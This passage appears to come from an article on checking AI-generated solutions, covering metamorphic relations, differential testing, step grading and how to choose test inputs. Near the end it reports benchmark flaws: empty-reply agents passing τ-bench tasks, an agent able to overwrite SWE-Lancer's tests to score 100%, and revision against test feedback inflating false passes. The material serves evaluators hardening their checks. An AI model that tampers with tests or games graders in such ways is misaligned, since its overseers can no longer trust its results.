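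In the remaining 20, the model used the wrong value to calculate the answer, and the answer still matched. One problem asks for 9 times the difference between two quantities, where the first is 5 more than the second. The model calculated the second as 15 instead of 6. The difference is 5 either way, so the answer is 45, or 22 modulo 23. Changing the numbers used to calculate the second quantity would never expose this error, but checking the intermediate value would.

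These percentages are a poor guide to ordinary mathematics. Two quantities are often equal because there are only 23 possible values, and about 15% of the problems have the answer 0. The model also had only 124 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of current systems. The more general result is that a correct answer became weaker evidence of correct working as the problems grew longer than those in training.

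The program also misses some errors because it checks which quantities enter a step but not how the model combines them. In one solution, the model multiplied the number of crocodiles by the number of bones in a lizard and the number of lizards by the number of bones in a crocodile. The program accepted the working even though the answer was wrong. Some accepted solutions with correct answers may contain the same kind of mistake.

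In a further experiment, Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on problems paired with the working for unrelated problems. It still correctly answered 82% of problems with up to 15 operations, even though the working it wrote belonged to other problems. Most of these successes were on short problems. The steps a model writes therefore may not be how it reached the answer. An evaluator who wants a usable derivation still has to judge the written steps, but a flaw in them doesn't prove that the model would get the next problem wrong.

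### Repeated attempts

Researchers often report pass@N, the share of problems for which at least one of N attempts gives the right answer. A single lucky attempt is enough, so the measure becomes less reliable as N grows. If a fraction q of attempts at a problem are wrong yet pass, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one such pass is

1 − (1 − q)^N.

If q is 2%, a hundred attempts produce at least one false pass 87% of the time.

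| Attempts that are wrong yet pass (q) | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | over 99% |

The formula applies to the false-pass rate of each problem, and using an average over many problems can give a misleading result. Suppose the 2% average comes from a tenth of the problems, each with a rate of 20%, while the rest never produce a false pass. A hundred attempts at each problem would then produce at least one false pass on only about 10% of the problems.

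Coincidentally correct answers are more likely when the possible answers come from a small range. In the AIME, a competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, random guessing has a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Mang and colleagues measured pass@1,024 on the 2024 AIME for their small model. Requiring sound reasoning as well as a correct answer lowered the score by 31.2 percentage points, to 26.7%. The stricter score had almost stopped rising after about 64 attempts, while the standard one kept improving.

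In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether better ways of using many attempts would help. They had people read solutions from open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters step by step. The annotators could ignore minor errors that didn't affect the answer, so this study was more lenient than the physics one. Correct answers with flawed reasoning appeared across models, difficulty levels and methods of generating solutions.

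Four methods use a model to score solutions or their steps, and none significantly reduced the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning. The first generates N solutions and keeps the one that a separate scoring model rates highest. The second adds up the scores of all solutions that share an answer, chooses the answer with the highest total, and keeps the highest-rated solution with that answer. The other two build solutions step by step while a model scores the steps.

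The method that adds up scores can't separate a flawed solution from a sound one with the same answer, because both count towards the same total. Pass@N was still the measure most susceptible to coincidentally correct answers, probably because one lucky solution among a hundred is enough to count as a pass but usually loses a vote.

### Changing the numbers

The most direct remedy is to vary the problem. *Putnam-AXIOM* (Gulati, Miranda and colleagues, 2025) collects 522 problems from the Putnam, a mathematics competition for North American university students, and includes programs that generate altered versions of 100 of them. OpenAI's o1-preview, the strongest model tested, scored 41.9% on the original problems but about 22% on the altered ones. The researchers take this drop as a sign that models had memorised the originals.

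Most of these changes, though, are of little use for exposing wrong methods. In 63 of the 100 problems, the programs change the variable names but not the constants, so the correct answer stays the same. A drop in accuracy on these problems can show that a model depends on familiar wording, but an invalid method that gave the right answer before will give it again. Only the other 37 problems, which have new constants, test whether the method works for other numbers.

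EngTrace varies the numbers in every problem. Each of its 150 templates is a short program that draws realistic values, writes the question, and calculates the answer and every intermediate quantity. Gull and colleagues gave 11 models 15 versions of each template. The models' average scores ranged from 81% to 99%, but the share of templates they solved in all 15 versions ranged from 31% to 90%.

GPT-5.4 mini scored 97% but solved every version of only 72% of the templates. Random slips can explain this gap, so it doesn't show how often a wrong method happened to give the right answer. If the model's errors had fallen at random, the gap would have been larger, with every version solved for only about 62% of the templates. Experts who read a sample of wrong answers from four models, including this one, also attributed most of them to calculation slips. If a system solves some versions and fails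 others, the evaluator has to read the failures to find out whether the method was wrong.

Changing the numbers in a problem is a stronger test when it also changes the required method. In one template, a pumping station has either several pumps in series, where the first failure stops the station, or two pumps in parallel, where the station runs until both fail. A solver that always assumes the pumps are in series would pass every series version. In 92 of the 150 templates, different versions require different steps.

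The reference solution must also be right for every set of numbers, which is harder than being right for one. A panel of language models approved 147 of the templates, but a majority of the human experts rejected 15 of those in the first round of review. The developers then corrected and rechecked templates until all three experts reviewing each one approved it.

### Asking for a general formula

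An evaluator can also test many inputs with one question by asking for a formula instead of a number and comparing it with the reference at many points. For example, Gulati and colleagues adapted a problem that asks which positive integers n have a certain property. The answer is 1 and every positive integer that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4 (1, 2, 6, 10, ...). Their version asks for the sum of the first k such numbers, which is 2k² − 4k + 3.

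Suppose a solver finds that 1 and 2 have the property and guesses that the numbers with the property are the powers of two. The sum of the first k would then be 2^k − 1. This agrees with the correct formula for k = 1 and k = 2, but at k = 3 it gives 7 instead of 9. A question about only the first two numbers would not have revealed the mistake.

However, a correct formula doesn't prove that the solver had a valid argument. Someone who tests the integers up to 6 will find 1, 2 and 6, with running totals of 1, 3 and 9. The only quadratic through these three totals is 2k² − 4k + 3, which is the right formula, so the solver can guess it from three cases without proving it. Asking for a formula therefore guards against numerical coincidences much better than against true rules that the solver never proved.

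### Grading the steps

Finding the remaining flaws requires reading the argument, and researchers have tried using language models to do this. Wang and colleagues found that even GPT-4o was poor at spotting flawed reasoning behind correct answers. Yeadon and colleagues tested eight newer and more varied models on their physics solutions, with and without the reference answer. The figures below are averages over the eight models, and the second row combines the published rates for each kind of error.

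| Solutions | Flagged without the reference answer | Flagged with it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, no error (130) | 35% | 24% |
| Correct answer, error in the reasoning (24) | 52% | 44% |

Giving graders the reference answer didn't help them find errors in solutions that reached the correct answer. The share of these flawed solutions that they flagged fell slightly, but the fall could be due to chance (the 95% confidence interval for the change is −20 to +3 percentage points). For solutions with a wrong answer, the share flagged rose by 30 percentage points, because graders can tell that something is wrong by comparing the solution's answer with the reference. An evaluation that mixes both groups would make the graders look much better at checking reasoning than they are.

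Without the reference, an average grader would flag about 45 of the 130 sound solutions and 12 or 13 of the 24 flawed ones, so nearly four in five of its flags on correct answers would be false alarms. The best grader, Claude Fable 5, was far more precise and flagged only 4% of the sound solutions.

A wrong reference answer can make graders less likely to flag a wrong solution. When Yeadon and colleagues told graders that a solution's own wrong answer was the correct one, the share of these solutions flagged was 66 percentage points lower than with the true answer and 39 points lower than with no reference. Reference answers can easily be wrong by accident, as they were for 16 of the 99 questions they had reviewed closely. Graders of reasoning should therefore first read the solution without the reference answer.

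EngTrace relies mainly on fixed checks. Its program searches for the known intermediate values, recomputes the solution's displayed arithmetic, and uses a language model to check the rest. The arithmetic check and the language model together found only 36% of the flawed steps that experts had marked in solutions with correct answers.

The search for intermediate values also penalised a valid shortcut. One problem asks how fast a fluid rotates at a given point, and the reference solution calculates two derivatives there before combining them. A model that first simplified the expression got the right result but received credit for only one of the three expected values.

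Gull and colleagues also planted 60 mistakes that no numerical check can find. In one, the correct step divides the area of a water channel, A, by the length of its wetted edge, P. They changed only the stated rule:

R = P/A = 6.48/7.5 = 0.864.

The area A is 6.48 and the edge P is 7.5. The calculation correctly uses A/P, which gives 0.864, but the written rule is P/A, which would give 1.16. The fixed checks caught none of the 60 mistakes, and four language models caught between 13% and 37%. Changing the problem wouldn't expose the mistake either if the system keeps stating one rule and calculating with the other.

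Step grading can also improve the solutions. Mang and colleagues trained their small model with a grader that scores the whole argument against a list of criteria for each problem. Unexplained jumps fell by 71%, and the share of AIME problems solved with sound reasoning in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. The standard measure, which counts any correct final answer, was still 21.3 points higher, which means that many correct answers still came from flawed arguments.

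### Formal proof

In a formal proof, a program such as Lean checks that every step follows from the ones before, so it would reject an unexplained jump or a rule tested on only three cases. It also catches neglected preconditions. For example, the solver can't cancel x from both sides of an equation without proving that x isn't zero. Wang and colleagues note that formal proofs avoid the problem of right answers with flawed reasoning, but they call translating ordinary mathematical statements into formal ones a significant challenge.

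The program checks only the formal statement, so an evaluator still has to compare that statement with the original problem. If someone translates "for every positive integer" as "for every positive integer up to 10", a solver can produce a valid proof by testing ten cases. In physics, the formal statement also contains a choice of model. A proof can confirm that a frequency falls when a formula's mass term grows, but someone has to decide whether that formula describes a violin with a mute.

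## Checks that compare several runs or several solutions

Most AI-generated work comes without a formal proof, which would cover every input, and there may be no reference solution either. An evaluator can still run the work several times and check whether the outputs are consistent with each other, or generate several solutions and check whether they agree.

### Metamorphic relations

A metamorphic relation is a property that the outputs of two or more related runs must satisfy together. For the sine function, one such relation is sin(π − x) = sin x. The tester runs the program on a source input, such as x = 0.1, and then on the follow-up input π − 0.1, which is about 3.04. The two outputs must match, apart from rounding.

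Suppose the program computes x − x³/6, the first two terms of the series for sin x. At x = 0.1 its error is under one part in a million, so a tester who compares the output with a reference value will probably accept it. At the follow-up input, π − 0.1, the program returns about −1.65 instead of 0.0998. The tester can see the error without knowing the sine of π − 0.1, because the two outputs should be equal.

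If the first output is right, an equality like this one determines the right output at the follow-up input, so the check there is as strict as a comparison with a reference. If the tester doesn't know whether the first output is right, a mismatch still shows that at least one of the two outputs is wrong. A wrong program passes if both inputs lie in its agreement set, or if its wrong outputs also satisfy the relation. For example, a program that returns twice the sine satisfies this relation at every input.

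In *Metamorphic Testing* (1998), Chen, Cheung and Yiu introduced the method as a way to learn more from tests that a program has passed. Segura, Sánchez and colleagues note in a survey that earlier work on numerical programs had already used identities to check outputs.

One of the 1998 examples is a program that looks for a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the part it searches. When it moves to the upper half, a mistake makes it skip one number. In the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, it correctly finds 25 in sixth place. The numbers on either side, 18 and 40, must then be in fifth and seventh place, but the program fails to find either. It also fails to find 10, but it correctly finds 4, 6 and 15.

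Relations are most useful when nobody knows the right output. In a large road network, for example, it is hard to confirm that a route is the shortest. But if every road runs both ways, the shortest distance from A to B must equal the shortest distance from B to A.

### Relations for the reduced mass

As before, swapping the masses or checking the units doesn't expose the wrong reduced mass, (a + b)/4. Multiplying both masses by 10 doesn't either, because any formula that has units of mass and depends only on a and b then gives a result ten times as large.

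Two physical facts are more useful. If one body is far heavier than the other, it barely moves, so the reduced mass is close to the lighter mass. For masses of 2 and 1,000,000, the correct formula gives almost exactly 2 and the wrong one gives about 250,000. The reduced mass also can't exceed the lighter mass. For masses of 1 and 4, the correct formula gives 0.8 and the wrong one gives 1.25.

The bound is a weaker test than a comparison with the correct formula, because (a + b)/4 violates the bound only when one mass is more than three times the other. If a tester draws both masses uniformly from 0 to 1, that happens in a third of draws, while comparing with the correct value at a 1% tolerance catches the mistake in 82%.

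Both checks use a single run, but the first becomes a metamorphic relation if the tester doubles the very large mass and requires the result to stay almost the same. The wrong formula fails this test because its result nearly doubles.

The table shows the results of these checks on the six wrong reduced-mass formulas from the earlier section. The bound test uses masses of 1 and 4 in both orders, and the last column uses a = 2 and b = 1,000,000.

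| Wrong formula | Swap the masses | Scale both masses | Not above the smaller mass | Close to a when b is huge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a + b)/4 | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| √(ab)/2 | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| a²/(a + b) | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| ab/2 | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| a/(a + b) | fail | fail | pass | fail |
| ab/(1 + b) | fail | fail | fail | pass |

A relation is useful only if plausible mistakes break it. An evaluator can measure this with mutants, which are versions of a solution with deliberate mistakes. Swapping and scaling each expose three of the six formulas, but two of these are the same, so together they expose four. The check with a huge mass exposes five, and swapping exposes the one it misses. These counts are only a guide, since *A semantic mutation metric for metamorphic relation adequacy in scientific computing programs* (2026) treats detecting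 mutants and detecting real defects as related but distinct.

### How many relations it takes to replace a reference

In *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?*, Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2014) measured how close a few metamorphic relations come to a full reference. They used five Java programs, including one that multiplies matrices and one that packs items into knapsacks. Students with three hours of training had ninety minutes per program to write relations. The students produced 99 valid relations and 11 invalid ones, which the trainers removed.

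The researchers then ran the relations on mutants of the programs. They scored a set of relations 0 if it caught no more mutants than random tests that detect only crashes, and 1 if it caught as many mutants as 1,000 random tests with a full reference. On average, three to six randomly chosen relations were enough to score 0.9, depending on the program. Of the 99 individual relations, 19 scored at least 0.9 and 14 scored below 0.1.

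Using all the relations for a program gave scores from 0.96 to 1.18. A score can exceed 1 because some of the follow-up inputs were not in the random tests.

Varied relations also did better than similar ones. Four assessors grouped relations that seemed alike, and the researchers formed sets by picking relations from different groups. In 14 of the 20 combinations of assessor and program, these sets caught significantly more mutants than random sets of the same size, and their results varied less.

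The relations also exposed three real faults in two of the original programs, before the researchers had made any mutants. Anyone using those programs as reference solutions would have compared other work with wrong outputs.

These results come from well-defined tasks and mutants with one small change each. Three to six relations may not be enough when the requirements are vaguer or the mistake is in the choice of method.

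### Relations for AI-generated optimisation models

Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, applied relations to mathematical models that language models write from a description in words. Such a model might be used to find the cheapest delivery plan that meets every order with a limited number of trucks. A solver program computes the best plan, and evaluators usually check only its total cost or profit.

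The relations follow from the role that each number plays in the description:

- More capacity can't make the best result worse, and a larger requirement can't make it better.
- If every requirement is zero and the model contains only costs, the minimum cost must be zero.
- Making an activity extremely expensive must have the same effect as removing it.
- Swapping all the data of two interchangeable products can't change the best result.

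Li and Hai made 6,947 mutants of 326 correct models and used three kinds of mutant as controls. Of the other 5,545, 23.8% still gave the correct best value, so a comparison with the right answer would accept them. The relations caught 40.4% of these false passes and flagged none of the 326 correct models.

A simpler check did much worse on correct models, flagging 54.9% of them. It changes a capacity drastically and reports a fault if the best value moves by less than 5%, on the assumption that the model left the capacity out. But even in a correct model, changing a capacity often has no effect when another limit is tighter.

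The 40.4% depends partly on having a correct description of the model's structure, which an evaluator may not have. Some of the tests use this description to determine, for example, that setting a certain capacity to zero must make the problem unsolvable. Without the description, the detection rate for all 6,947 mutants fell from 44.5% to 29.2%.

| Mistake in the model | Caught with the correct structure | Caught without it |
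|---|---|---|
| Maximises instead of minimising, or the reverse | 100% | 100% |
| Reverses a limit, such as "at least" for "at most" | 73.3% | 49.6% |
| Leaves out a constraint | 42.9% | 0% |
| Multiplies one number by 10 | 38.8% | 38.5% |
| Doubles the whole cost or profit formula | 0% | 0% |

A model that lacks a constraint is still consistent with itself, so relations alone can't show that one is missing. If a number in the model is ten times too large, changing it still moves the result in the right direction, and swapping two products is almost the only relation that catches the error. Li and Hai regard doubling the whole formula as harmless because the best plan stays the same, but the reported cost would be wrong.

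Results were weaker on models written by an AI system. The researchers used Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, to generate several solutions to each problem in four benchmarks. Based on their published counts, the relations flagged about 20% of the solutions with a wrong best value and 16% of those with a correct one. A newer language model acting as judge flagged 96.5% of the solutions with a wrong value, but also 35.6% of those with a correct value.

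On the NL4OPT benchmark, the relations flagged 155 of the 562 solutions with a correct value. Li and Hai examined all 155 and found that 36 were false passes, in which a defective model had the right value by coincidence. False passes therefore made up at least 6% of the 562, which is a lower bound because nobody examined the unflagged solutions.

The other 119 alarms occurred because a language model misread the role of a number, for example by treating the hours needed per item as a total requirement. The relations are mathematically valid, but a tester who applies them to the wrong numbers will reject correct work. Skipping tests that conflicted with how the solution used a number cut the 155 flags to 13, but also reduced the share of wrong solutions caught on this benchmark from 27.6% to 15.9%.

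### Relations that are wrong themselves

A language model can also propose a false relation, such as that doubling one mass should double the reduced mass. The correct formula violates this relation, since it gives 0.5 for masses of 1 and 1 but 0.67 for masses of 2 and 1. The wrong formula ab/2 satisfies it, so the check would reject correct work and accept wrong work.

Often the relation fails only on unusual inputs. *Investigating Metamorphic Fuzz Oracle Enhancement via Large Language Models* (2026) describes a relation, written by a language model, that adding spaces to the end of a file should not change the content a program reads from it. This is usually true, but in some blocks of text the spaces are part of the content, so the test raised false alarms. The researchers showed ChatGPT examples of these and asked it to correct the test. The new version mostly handled inputs like those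 examples, and other false alarms remained.

The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) warns that automatically generating relations may just move the difficulty from writing them to checking that they are valid. It suggests having experts review the relations and testing them against specifications and existing tests. As with other checks, testing the relations on several known correct solutions can also reveal false rejections.

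False alarms are especially common when the task is ambiguous. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) gives the example of requiring a language model's output to stay the same when the tester paraphrases the input. *LLMORPH* (2026) reports over 560,000 runs of such tests on three language models. The researchers checked 937 violations by hand and found that between 0% and 70% were false alarms, depending on the relation and the task. The tasks were language tasks such as question answering, so the higher rates probably don't apply to numerical code.

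### Comparing independently generated solutions

Differential testing runs two or more programs for the same task on the same inputs and looks for different outputs. If each input has only one correct output, a difference proves that at least one program is wrong, though not which one. Agreement proves less, because the programs may all be wrong in the same way.

Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, turned this idea into a measure. Incoherence, I, is the probability that two programs from the same language model give different outputs on a random input. The error, E, is the probability that one program gives a wrong output. Two outputs can differ only if the first or the second is wrong, and each is wrong with probability E, so

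I ≤ 2E.

If two programs disagree on 12% of inputs, then at least 6% of outputs are wrong.

The rate at which programs disagree puts a lower limit on their error rate, but no upper limit. Suppose a share q of the programs make the same mistake on an input and the rest are right. Two programs drawn at random then disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). This probability is 18% whether a tenth or nine tenths of the programs are wrong, and it is zero when all of them are wrong.

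Valentin and colleagues had 16 language models each write ten programs per task in MBPP and HumanEval. For each of 1,000 generated inputs, they compared two of the ten programs, picked at random.

| Average over 16 models | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs that were wrong | 30.1% | 10.5% |
| Comparisons that showed a difference | 12.0% | 5.6% |
| Tasks with wrong outputs where some comparison showed a difference | 69% | 66% |
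| Outputs that were wrong when no comparison showed a difference | 18.7% | 4.7% |

Without using a reference, the method found about two thirds of the tasks with errors. But when the programs appeared to agree on an MBPP task, nearly a fifth of their outputs were wrong. Some of these apparent errors may come from mistakes in the benchmark's solutions, which served as the reference. The guaranteed minimum error is also low, at 6% for MBPP compared with a measured error of 30%.

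Increasing the number of programs helped more than increasing the number of inputs. With GPT-4o on MBPP, two programs per task were enough to detect 40% of the tasks with errors, ten detected 72%, and fifty detected 81%. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 inputs raised the share only from 71% to 74%. Making the model's choices more random also helped, probably because the programs then varied more.

The researchers report no false alarms, but that guarantee holds only when each input has exactly one correct output. This excludes tasks with several valid answers, such as finding any shortest route. It also excludes exact comparisons of GPU kernel outputs, because two correct kernels can round differently.

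### Mistakes that solutions share

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written by different people fail independently. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. In tests on a million random inputs, several programs failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

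In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed an initial screening of 200 tests. Of those 48 programs, 27 never failed on a million further inputs. But on 429 of the inputs, at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 such inputs expected by chance.

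Most of the shared failures came from a geometry mistake. Part of the task is to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, which depends on the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs instead used the circle that passes through all three points. The two circles are the same unless the triangle has an obtuse angle. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest circle has a radius of 5, while the circle through the points has a radius of 13.

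This mistake appeared in programs by different agents and in all three languages. Random tests are also likely to miss it. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million, the most that any single language group shared, has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests.

Ron and colleagues also tried every group of three programs, taking the majority output. The average number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups, and 68% of the groups never failed. Much of the improvement came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. The groups that failed averaged about 416 failures, which suggests that in most of them at least two programs had made the geometry mistake.

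Some disagreements in this experiment came from the task's tolerance rather than a mistake in the method. Some programs compared an angle with a limit in a way that is equivalent to the reference in exact arithmetic, but the tolerance made the two versions give different results when the angle was extremely close to the limit.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found similar overlap on 224 programming problems, using 12 models and five languages. If two programs fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests independently, they should both fail about F₁F₂/T of them. For example, two programs that each fail three of ten tests should share about one failure. On average, 65.9% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected under independence, rising to 71.8% on edge cases.

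Part of the overlap may be because some inputs are harder than others. But the researchers read the faulty code and found that even programs that failed different tests often had the same underlying fault.

Taking the majority output of five programs raised the average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. With five programs from the same model, the share was only 24%. Changing the prompt made little difference, so an evaluator who wants independent solutions should use different models.

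A metamorphic relation can expose a mistake even if every solution makes it. If one of three points moves within the smallest circle enclosing them, the radius of the smallest enclosing circle can't grow. Moving (5, 1) to (5, 0.5) leaves the correct radius at 5, but the radius of the circle through all three points grows from 13 to 25.25.

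## A procedure for choosing evaluation inputs

An evaluator can choose most test inputs before seeing any AI-generated answer. In the steps below, the evaluator identifies possible mistakes first and then chooses inputs to expose them, because an input is informative only if some plausible mistake would change the output. To know the expected outputs, the evaluator needs a reference solution or cases small enough to work out by hand. An evaluator with neither can check metamorphic relations instead.

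1. List plausible wrong answers, including ones that use a different method. Mistakes that AI systems have already made on similar tasks are a good source, and so are the steps that a hurried solver would skip.
2. Find a separating input for each wrong answer, and run both programs to confirm that the oracle sees the difference. A tolerance or a later step may hide an error that looks obvious on paper.
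3. Don't rely only on easy cases. Zeros, ones, equal arguments, symmetric or sorted lists, data without duplicates and sizes that divide evenly all make different methods agree. They are still useful as extra tests, because some faults appear only there.
4. Vary the structure of the input as well as the size of its numbers. Multiplying every value by 10 leaves the order, the ties, the gaps and the group sizes unchanged, so it rarely exposes a mistake in handling them.
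5. Keep some ordinary random inputs, which can expose mistakes that nobody listed.
6. Submit trivial outputs, such as all zeros, a constant, an empty reply or the input returned unchanged. If one of these passes, the check accepts answers that involve no work at all.
7. Run several correct solutions that different people or systems wrote. The reference always passes its own tests, so only other correct solutions can reveal that a test is too strict.
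8. Hide the inputs and the test results from the system under test, which could otherwise fit its answer to them.
9. Report which wrong answers still pass, so that readers know what a pass doesn't rule out.

The list of possible errors in the first step is too narrow if it includes only small slips. Yu, Cao and colleagues read 100 of the patches that their stricter tests for SWE-bench Verified had rejected. The logic was wrong in 47, and another 35 fixed the main case but missed others. Only 14 were type mismatches, boundary mistakes or off-by-one errors.

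Tests that these researchers aimed at particular wrong answers also exposed patches that their tests of unrun lines had missed.

### A worked example: an average over groups

Suppose an AI system has to write a program that averages the scores of two groups. Every recorded score counts equally, and the program should leave out missing scores. The evaluator starts with this table:

- Group A: 2, 4
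- Group B: 6, 6, 12, missing

The five recorded scores add up to 30, so the correct mean is 6. A program that averages the two group means returns (3 + 8)/2 = 5.5, and one that counts the missing score as zero returns 30/6 = 5. But a program that drops repeated values averages 2, 4, 6 and 12 and also returns 6, because the repeated value is 6 and removing a value equal to the mean never changes the mean.

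Changing the 12 to 17 moves the mean away from the repeated value. The correct program and the three wrong ones then give four different results, so the output also shows which of the three mistakes a program made. A 4% tolerance would still accept 7.25, though the correct answer is 7.

The last three rows of the table below add mistakes that were not on the original list. Even the improved input doesn't catch two of them. One is rounding down, which has no effect because the right answer is a whole number. The other is stopping at the missing score, which comes last, so the program has already read all the other scores. The last column uses 2, 4 for group A and 6, missing, 18, 6 for group B, which exposes all six mistakes.

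| Method | With 12 | With 17 | With 18, reordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 6 | 7 | 7.2 |
| Averages the group means | 5.5 | 6.33 | 6.5 |
| Drops repeated values | 6 (passes) | 7.25 | 7.5 |
| Counts the missing score as zero | 5 | 5.83 | 6 |
| Takes the median | 6 (passes) | 6 | 6 |
| Rounds down to a whole number | 6 (passes) | 7 (passes) | 7 |
| Stops at the first missing score | 6 (passes) | 7 (passes) | 4 |

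A program that always returns 7.2 would pass the last test, so the evaluator should keep at least two inputs with different right answers. The evaluator should also run correct programs that use different methods. One program could weight each group's mean by its number of recorded scores. Another could replace each missing score with the overall mean, which looks like a mistake but gives the right average for every table.

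Some wrong programs still pass. For example, a program that treats zeros as missing gets all three tables right because none of them contains a score of 0. The evaluator can add a score of 0 to one of the tables or report that the tests don't cover this mistake.

### How many random inputs are enough

If a mistake shows up on a share p of the inputs that an evaluator might draw, n independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. To keep this probability at or below δ, the evaluator needs

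n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p).

For p = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives 89.8, so the evaluator needs 90 draws.

| Share of inputs that expose the mistake (p) | Draws for a 99% chance of catching it |
|---|---|
| 30% | 13 |
| 5% | 90 |
| 1% | 459 |
| 0.1% | 4,603 |
| 0 | no number is enough |

The textbook *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017) uses the same calculation to argue for targeted tests. If a targeted test raises the failure rate from 1% to 30%, about 13 runs give the same confidence as 460 runs at the original rate.

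The formula covers one mistake at a time. Suppose an evaluator wants at most a 1% chance of missing any of 20 mistakes, each with p = 0.05. Replacing δ with δ/20 in the formula gives 149 draws, which is enough even if the mistakes are unrelated.

When p = 0, every draw misses the mistake, and (1 − p)^n stays at 1 however large n is. This can easily happen by accident. If the evaluator's program generates tables with ten scores in each group and none missing, the mean of the group means always equals the overall mean, so the wrong method would pass on all of even a million such tables. The evaluator has to change how the program generates tables, for example by drawing the size of each group at random.

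Evaluators rarely know p for the mistakes that worry them. After 90 passes, they can say only that a mistake affecting at least 5% of inputs from that distribution would have had at most a 1% chance of going undetected. A mistake that affects 0.1% of inputs would go undetected in 90 draws 91% of the time. *STADS* (2018), a paper on estimating the risk that remains when tests find nothing, cites a conjecture by Hamlet and Voas that reliability beyond 100 million failure-free runs will probably never be testable. By the formula, a 99% chance of catching a fault that affects one input in 100 million requires about 460 million draws.

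### Testing the check itself

Trivial agents sometimes score higher than real ones. τ-bench tests AI agents on customer service tasks, and its airline section includes requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. For these, the grader checks that the agent has left the database unchanged. Zhu, Jin and colleagues found that an agent that returns only empty replies passes 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passes 35%. In a few other tasks, the grader only checks that the reply contains the right text, so an agent that prints the entire database passes.

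False rejections are harder to rule out with a few examples. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) audited 33 studies of how researchers judge patches. One of those studies examined a filter that kept all 29 correct patches in a sample of machine-made fixes but rejected 16 of 194 developer-written patches, or 8%. If a check rejects 8% of correct solutions, five correct solutions will all pass about two thirds of the time.

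Tests written by models seldom both accept correct solutions and reject incorrect ones. *SWEPatchTest* (Wu et al., 2026) measures this on 619 programming tasks by running generated tests on pools of correct and incorrect patches. It reports that the best configuration distinguished the original faulty program from the reference fix in 59% of tasks, but judged every sampled patch correctly in only 9%. One misjudged patch is enough to fail a task, so the 9% figure depends on how many patches each pool contains. The labels also come from the benchmarks' official tests, which contain errors themselves.

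Hiding the test code is not enough if the system learns after each attempt whether it passed. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o revised patches using generated tests, while the researchers withheld the benchmark's own tests. For each model, 22 more patches passed the generated tests after revision than before. But the number that passed those tests and failed the withheld ones also rose, by 14 for Claude and 13 for GPT-4o. False passes therefore made up about three fifths of the net gain, compared with about a quarter of the patches that passed before revision.

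The system also mustn't be able to change the tests. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the tests were stored in a password-protected archive on the same file system as the agent's work. Zhu, Jin and colleagues found that an agent could overwrite them without the password and score 100% without doing any of the jobs.

Wu and colleagues recommend that the final report include separate counts of the wrong work a check rejects, the correct work it keeps and the cases that remain undecided, along with the cost. Zhu, Jin and colleagues found that eight of the ten benchmarks they assessed came with no acknowledgment of flaws in their design or implementation.

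### Severity

A general principle developed by the philosopher Deborah Mayo fits this procedure. Its weakest form, in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), is that agreement with a claim is bad evidence for it if the method was almost certain to find agreement whether or not the claim was true. A stronger version, in *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2025), requires that the data agree with the claim and that the claim would very probably not have passed the test so well if it were false.

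A test can be severe for one claim and worthless for another. If a program returns 6 for the table with 12, that is good evidence that it doesn't count missing scores as zero, because it would then have returned 5. It is no evidence that the program keeps repeated values, because dropping them also gives 6. For n random inputs, the severity of the tests for a given mistake is the chance that at least one input exposes it, which is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance that a single input does.

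Mayo argues that the severity of a test should affect how people judge evidence even after the data are in, and many Bayesian statisticians disagree. An evaluator can use the idea without settling that dispute, because a severe test is one with a small c, the chance that wrong work passes, and c is already part of the formula, derived from Bayes' theorem, for the share of accepted work that is wrong.

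*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) applies the principle to the claim that an algorithm predicts the intended quantity. It treats this claim as a hypothesis and presents a test that an algorithm predicting something else would probably fail.

A serious objection is that a list of wrong answers leaves out the ones nobody has thought of. Mayo warns against the similar fallacy of accepting a hypothesis because it beats one rival when others remain. For example, a white swan refutes the claim that all swans are black, but it hardly shows that 90% of swans are white.

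Roberts (2013), in *Coping With Severe Test Anxiety*, applies this objection to Mayo's own account. Newton's theory of gravity passed many tests in which general relativity predicts the same results to within the measurement errors of the time. If general relativity is true, Newton's theory would have passed those tests despite being false, so they were not severe, even though nobody had yet thought of general relativity.

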